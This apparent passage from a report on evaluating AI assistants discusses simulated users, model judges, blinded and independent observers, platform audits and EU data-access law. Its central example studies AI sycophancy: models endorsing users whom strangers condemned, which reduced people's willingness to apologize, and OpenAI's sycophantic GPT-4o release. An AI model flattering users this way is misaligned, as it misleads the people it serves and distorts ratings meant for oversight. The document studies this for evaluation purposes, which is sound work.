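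In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark and found that the errors vary between groups of people. They sorted 18 tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers, then compared those rates with its success rates with real people. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

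Simulated results were also inaccurate for the hardest tasks, which the agent failed in all five simulated attempts but completed with 30.8% of Americans. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a fresh set of simulated attempts would probably have included some successes.

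None of these studies compared how simulated and real users change over weeks. Even if a simulated user answered exactly as a real person would today, the two could respond quite differently after six months with an assistant.

### One model in every role

Many tests use similar models as the user, the assistant and the judge. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025) developed the proposal by Shah and colleagues into a shopping test with 120 simulated users, and used GPT-4o-mini in all three roles. In *LifeSim*, Qwen3-32B is the simulated user, one of three judges and one of the assistants being tested.

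Suppose the same model plays the assistant, the user and the judge, and it wrongly predicts that people like long, courteous answers. It writes them as the assistant, thanks the assistant for them as the user, and gives them high marks as the judge. Running more simulated conversations would only repeat the error.

It is less clear how much this inflates scores in practice. Qwen3-32B did get the highest mark in LifeSim for fitting answers to the user's persona, but only by 0.2 points out of 100. Dou and colleagues found no sign that the five models they checked favoured their own answers when judging. When Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent, it succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so having the same model in both roles didn't make the tasks easier.

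A simulated user's errors do more harm when it is used to train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model prompted to act like a user, and the assistant's scores with that simulator rose. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. A second assistant was trained with a simulator that had been trained on real users' messages, and people preferred this assistant to the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

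Training a simulator on real messages doesn't completely solve the problem. The second simulator was trained on messages from people who used ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024, so it may imitate habits those people picked up from older assistants. Zhou and colleagues found that four simulators with specialized training resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. A simulator that is useful for practising open-ended conversation can still be bad at playing a customer with a detailed problem.

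### Good uses for simulated users

Simulated users work well for finding faults in an assistant's memory. In the test by Kaur and colleagues, a simulated retired man asked for magnesium supplements to help with leg cramps and sleep. The assistant's third suggestion was a sticker showing keyboard shortcuts, because he had been interested in electronics. Anyone reading the transcript can see that the assistant applied an old preference where it didn't belong. An engineer can fix the fault and repeat the same conversations with the same simulated customer, which she couldn't do with a real one.

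Simulated users can also reduce the number of versions that need a human trial. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with a role-playing model did much worse when tested with a simulator trained on real messages, so testing with an unfamiliar simulator can expose some failures early. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. At the costs Dou and colleagues report, about $1,000 would pay for 10,000 simulated conversations or fewer than 200 with people.

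The smaller set has to suit what the evaluator wants to learn. An hour with each participant may be enough to test whether an assistant remembers a change of diet. To find out whether the assistant changes what people want, the evaluator needs to follow participants for weeks and compare them with people who don't have it.

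## Can independent observers judge better than users?

An evaluator who can't rely on a user's verdict, or simulate it, can ask an *independent observer*, which is a person, model or institution that the system hasn't adapted to. For example, a user's assistant may have spent six months agreeing with her. A stranger who reads their conversations hasn't had that experience, so it hasn't changed the stranger's standards, but the stranger also knows much less about the user's life.

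### Blinded assessors

Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients. Someone who knows she got the new treatment may report feeling better because she expects to. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients' own reports exaggerated benefits by 0.56 standard deviations in trials where patients knew their treatment, compared with trials where they didn't. Drug trials can use dummy pills to hide who got the drug, but researchers can't hide psychotherapy from the person receiving it. They can still hide it from the person who measures the result, called a *blinded outcome assessor*.

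*The impact of blinding on trial results* pools earlier research on whether blinding assessors helps. Trials with unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits, but the certainty is low, partly because the underlying studies are at risk of bias. Comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial are more convincing. For yes-or-no outcomes, they show with moderate certainty that unblinded assessment probably inflates the benefit. For subjective ratings on a scale, one study of such comparisons estimated the inflation at about 0.2 standard deviations.

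Even so, many trials don't blind the people who assess outcomes. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed 258 trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of them, someone had to assess the outcome, and patients, staff or others knew who was receiving which treatment. Few of these 125 trials reported blinding the assessor.

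An evaluator comparing two versions of an assistant could show assessors unlabeled transcripts from both in random order. Personalization may still reveal which version is which, for example when only one mentions the user's dog by name. To check for this, the evaluator can ask assessors to guess which version produced each transcript. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

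Blinding protects against the assessor's expectations, but not against a change in the person she assesses. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, of which 44 reported blinded assessors. But 26 of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in about themselves, so at least 18 of the trials with blinded assessors must have used them. If therapy has changed what a patient means by "often anxious", blinding the researcher who collects the form doesn't correct for that. An interviewer who asked Ruth how satisfied she was with her film service would have the same problem. To check Ruth's standards, the assessor has to judge something herself.

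### Friends and relatives

Personality researchers often ask people who know someone well to describe that person, and call these descriptions *informant reports*. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Simine Vazire, 2010) compared 165 students' ratings of themselves with ratings by their friends and by strangers, and checked them all against tests and behaviour in a laboratory. The students were the best judges of their own anxiety. Their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, probably because people find it hard to be objective about qualities they badly want to have. All three groups judged talkativeness, which anyone can see, about equally well.

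Evaluators could ask users and the people who know them different questions about an assistant. A user can probably judge best whether her conversations with it calm her down, but her sister may be better able to judge whether she has become quicker to take offence. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic AI grew less satisfied with their social lives. Reports from people who knew them could have shown whether they had also become less pleasant to be around.

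Friends and relatives know much of the private context, but they are rarely blinded or neutral. A user's sister may resent the assistant, or the user may complain to it about her. Users who choose their own informants will tend to choose people who like them. Informants can also get used to a gradual change and stop noticing it. Asking the same people before and after the user starts using the assistant, and doing the same for a control group, would correct for a constant bias for or against the user, but not for resentment of the assistant.

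### What strangers think of AI advice

Strangers have no stake in the relationship, and many of them can judge the same case. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used strangers' verdicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole as a benchmark. People there describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers vote. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the poster and gave them to 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

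The corresponding human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. Individual readers often disagree with such votes, so a typical human adviser would have endorsed some of these posters. A second set of 3,027 general requests for advice avoids this problem. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of these cases, and the models' average was 48% higher (apparently in percentage points, which would make it 87%). These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly didn't. The median model gave 885 such replies, so the comparison leaves out most of the advice.

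Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from a post that Reddit users had condemned and GPT-4o had endorsed. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effects of the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

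| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that chose between the two kinds of reply by user ratings would pick the kind that made people less willing to apologize. The effect also appeared in participants' messages to the other person, where 75% of those who got the non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one.

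Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the quarrel about as much either way. Many also described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an assistant was biased would have been a poor way to find out.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much the sycophantic replies hardened people and how much the critical ones softened them. The harm is also less clear in the live chats, which are otherwise the most realistic test, because no crowd had judged those conflicts. Someone whose brother had cheated her out of money might have been right not to apologize, and the chatbot right to say so. The drop of 0.49 is good evidence of influence, but calling it harm assumes that most of these people owed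 somebody an apology.

Reddit's verdicts also have faults, since voters hear only one side of the story and may be stricter or more individualistic than other people. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the benchmark. This makes the differences between Reddit voters and other people less of a concern, but it doesn't address the problem of one-sided accounts.

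### Language models as judges

Cheng and colleagues collected over 100,000 replies from 11 models to more than 11,000 prompts. They classified the replies with a language model, after comparing its labels with people's. Large studies of transcripts now routinely do the same, including the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude.

The usual check is to have people label a sample and see how often the model agrees, but simple agreement can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are sycophantic. A judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human labeller 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

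*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

For the judge that never flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Even a fairly good judge can badly overstate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose it catches 90% of the sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 45 of the 50 sycophantic replies and about 48 of the remaining 950, for a total of about 9.3% instead of the true 5%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

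*true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

That gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the versions under test. Suppose version B is as sycophantic as version A but warmer, and the judge mistakes warmth for flattery in 10% of B's non-sycophantic replies. The judge will flag 14% of B's replies, and the same correction will put B's rate at 10.6%, about twice the true figure. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for replies from both versions.

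Model judges also have biases unrelated to sycophancy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They also padded some answers with reworded repetitions. Two of the three judges preferred the padded answers about nine times in ten, though GPT-4 rarely did. Those models are long out of date, and an evaluator can control for order by asking for a verdict in both orders. Length and style are harder to control for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

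A judge trained on users' approval may also prefer responses that agree with the user. Its ratings would then match users' ratings because of the same bias that makes those ratings suspect.

The human labels need the same scrutiny. A high kappa shows that the judge's ratings match the labellers', so if the labellers are long-standing users of the assistant under test, the check is circular because it relies on the same kind of judgment that the independent judge was meant to replace.

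### Testing a feed from outside

People and models can judge only what they are allowed to see, and the company that runs a system usually decides what that is. Some researchers have found ways around this. Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation for their experiment, because users could choose their own feed. The researchers used a browser extension to check compliance. They observed 89% of the participants who ran it on the assigned feed, while 85% of the full sample said they had mostly or always stayed on it.

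An extension can also change what people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used one on X. The extension intercepted posts before they appeared on the page, and a language model scored each post for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. The extension then moved high-scoring posts up or down the feed, depending on the participant's group.

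The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but so was the time in which it occurred. The experiment varied only the amount of this material in the feed, whereas switching between X's two feeds combines the effects of all the differences between them.

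The method works only in a desktop browser, while many people use social media mostly on their phones. It can reorder only the posts that X's servers send. Participants have to install software that reads their feed, which will put off people who value privacy. Still, researchers could use a similar extension to replace an assistant's flattering replies with plainer ones for a random half of volunteers, and so measure the effect of flattery without the company's help.

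Researchers can also use test accounts instead of recruiting people. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions during the 2022 midterm elections. Automated accounts first followed politicians from one party, then whomever Twitter suggested. The resulting networks were less politically uniform, and less likely to share false or misleading stories about the election, than networks built on social endorsement.

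Comparing two test accounts that differ in a single habit can show exactly how a system responds to that habit. But a test account has no opinions or tastes, so this kind of audit can't show how reading the suggestions for a year would affect a person.

### The dispute over Meta's election studies

Researchers have much more control when a company cooperates with them, as Meta did in the 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stresses that the outside academics had full independence and took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the project throughout as an independent observer. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger quotes Wagner's conclusion that the work was trustworthy but was "independence by permission from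 Meta" and not a model for future collaborations.

Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study illustrate his concern. Bagchi and colleagues objected that the published paper hadn't reported them. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said that it had been transparent with the researchers, and the editor said in September 2024 that no correction was warranted, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* relates. (A correction to the paper by Guess and colleagues did appear that December, not necessarily on this point.)

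Randomization still makes the study a fair comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's algorithm as it ran in those months. The dispute is over whether that algorithm resembled the one people normally use. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers who didn't know about the emergency changes couldn't judge how much this mattered.

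Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the academics had registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. A company that knew it was under study could improve its algorithm only for as long as the study lasted. We needn't suppose that Meta did this, since the changes were obviously meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, but the study's design couldn't have ruled it out.

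Observers who are independent of the company still face this problem, because they may not notice a change at all. The critics were also not fully independent, since their estimate used data Meta had supplied from a collection it had not updated since 2022. It would help both kinds of project if the company had to give researchers a dated log of major changes during a study.

### A legal right to data

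European law now gives researchers some access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), they must let qualified researchers use data already public on their sites. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and sets harder conditions. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge.

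The rule on public data has applied since 2023, but X's record shows that a right can be worth little without enforcement. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. The Commission later fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. The Commission also stated in its decision that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from collecting public data automatically, which should make some outside audits legally safer.

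The non-public data would be more useful for studying how a system changes its users. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. A company with a long-running holdout group may already know how a feature has changed people's behaviour. Outsiders with its records could check the analysis, although Article 40 gives them a right to data but not to run new experiments on the platform.

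So far this route has produced very little. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes its team's application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. In February the team learned that it had failed on five of seven points, including proof that it was independent of commercial interests. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said at about the same time that nobody had yet obtained access.

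According to Bruns, regulators still hadn't approved any requests for vetted access in mid-September. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied for access but not yet received it.

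EU law is also starting to cover AI assistants. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is not yet settled whether researchers will be able to request data about ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

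If that argument succeeds, a study of whether ChatGPT makes people more dependent on its advice could qualify, because the listed risks include harm to users' mental well-being, but a study of whether ChatGPT has lowered their standards for holiday itineraries probably couldn't. The rule on public data won't help much either way, because conversations with an assistant are mostly private.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of an assistant's behaviour before its release, using measures like theirs. These audits wouldn't need access to anyone's private conversations. They would detect an assistant that flatters new users, but could miss one that learns over several months which users want flattery.

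### What observers miss

Suppose Leila tells her assistant that she refused to lend her sister £500, and the assistant says she did the right thing. Ten strangers read the conversation and eight think she was mean. None of them knows that her sister gambles, because Leila told the assistant that in March and they are reading only a conversation from June. The assistant may have given good advice that looks like flattery to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier conversation.

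Giving the strangers the whole history would help, but it would also expose the sister, who never agreed to let anyone read about her gambling. Platforms have cited privacy as a reason to deny researchers access, although, as Bruns notes, they regularly sell such data. This inconsistency weakens the platforms' case, but the sister still has a legitimate complaint. Evaluators can remove names, ask for consent and let people withhold conversations, but each precaution also removes information, and the withheld conversations may be the ones that matter most.

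Even with every fact in front of them, the strangers might disagree because they have different values. Some think that family should always help, and others that an adult has to solve her own problems. Asking more people reduces the influence of any one person's quirks, but not of the errors they share. If the errors of any two observers have a correlation of *r*, then *n* observers are worth only this many fully independent ones:

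*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If observers' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, a panel of 100 is about as informative as three independent observers. Observers who use similar assistants may have come to share a view of what good advice sounds like, which would raise the correlation. The Reddit voters in Cheng and colleagues' study may have been largely unaffected by this, but such people will become harder to find. Evaluators can at least record how much each observer uses AI and check whether heavy users judge differently.

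A stranger's opinion that Leila should have lent the money gives nobody the right to make her assistant say so. If a company trained the assistant only on strangers' verdicts, it would avoid the risk of flattering Leila but risk imposing other people's morals on her. Observers are better placed to judge whether the assistant stated the facts correctly, mentioned the sister's point of view or overstated its certainty, because people with quite different ideas about family can agree on those things.

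### When user and observer disagree

A single disagreement between a user and observers is little evidence of who is right, but a change in how much they disagree can be informative. Suppose Leila rates her assistant's replies 6 out of 10 in January, and observers rate them 5. In June she rates the new replies 8, and the observers again give a 5. A constant difference in values or generosity can't explain why the gap grew from one point to three, because it would have affected both months equally.

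The assistant may have learned about Leila's life and improved in ways that strangers can't see. Leila may have become easier to please. Or the observers may have become stricter and so missed an improvement. To test the last possibility, the evaluator can have one panel rate the January and June replies together, in random order and without dates. To tell the other two apart, the evaluator can ask Leila to rate the January replies again, as Ruth could with her saved homepage.

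The evaluator can also tell each side what the other knows. If the observers change their minds when they hear about the gambling, they lacked context. If Leila changes hers when she learns that the assistant invented a statistic about family loans, she lacked a fact. She might also give way just because the observers sound authoritative. To check for this, the evaluator can show some users an equally confident argument for the assistant's advice and see whether they change their minds as readily. If nobody changes their mind, the disagreement is probably about values, and more data about the assistant won't resolve it.

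OpenAI's expert testers and the users in its A/B test disagreed in this way before the company released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Although the testers' unease didn't prove the users wrong, it was a reason to delay the release and read the conversations that users had liked most. That would have been much easier than withdrawing the model a few days later.

An evaluator who looks only at replies on which users and observers disagree would miss the errors they share. For example, both may believe a fluent explanation of a tax rule that doesn't exist and rate it highly. The evaluator should therefore also take a random sample of the replies that both groups liked and check their claims against the tax code.
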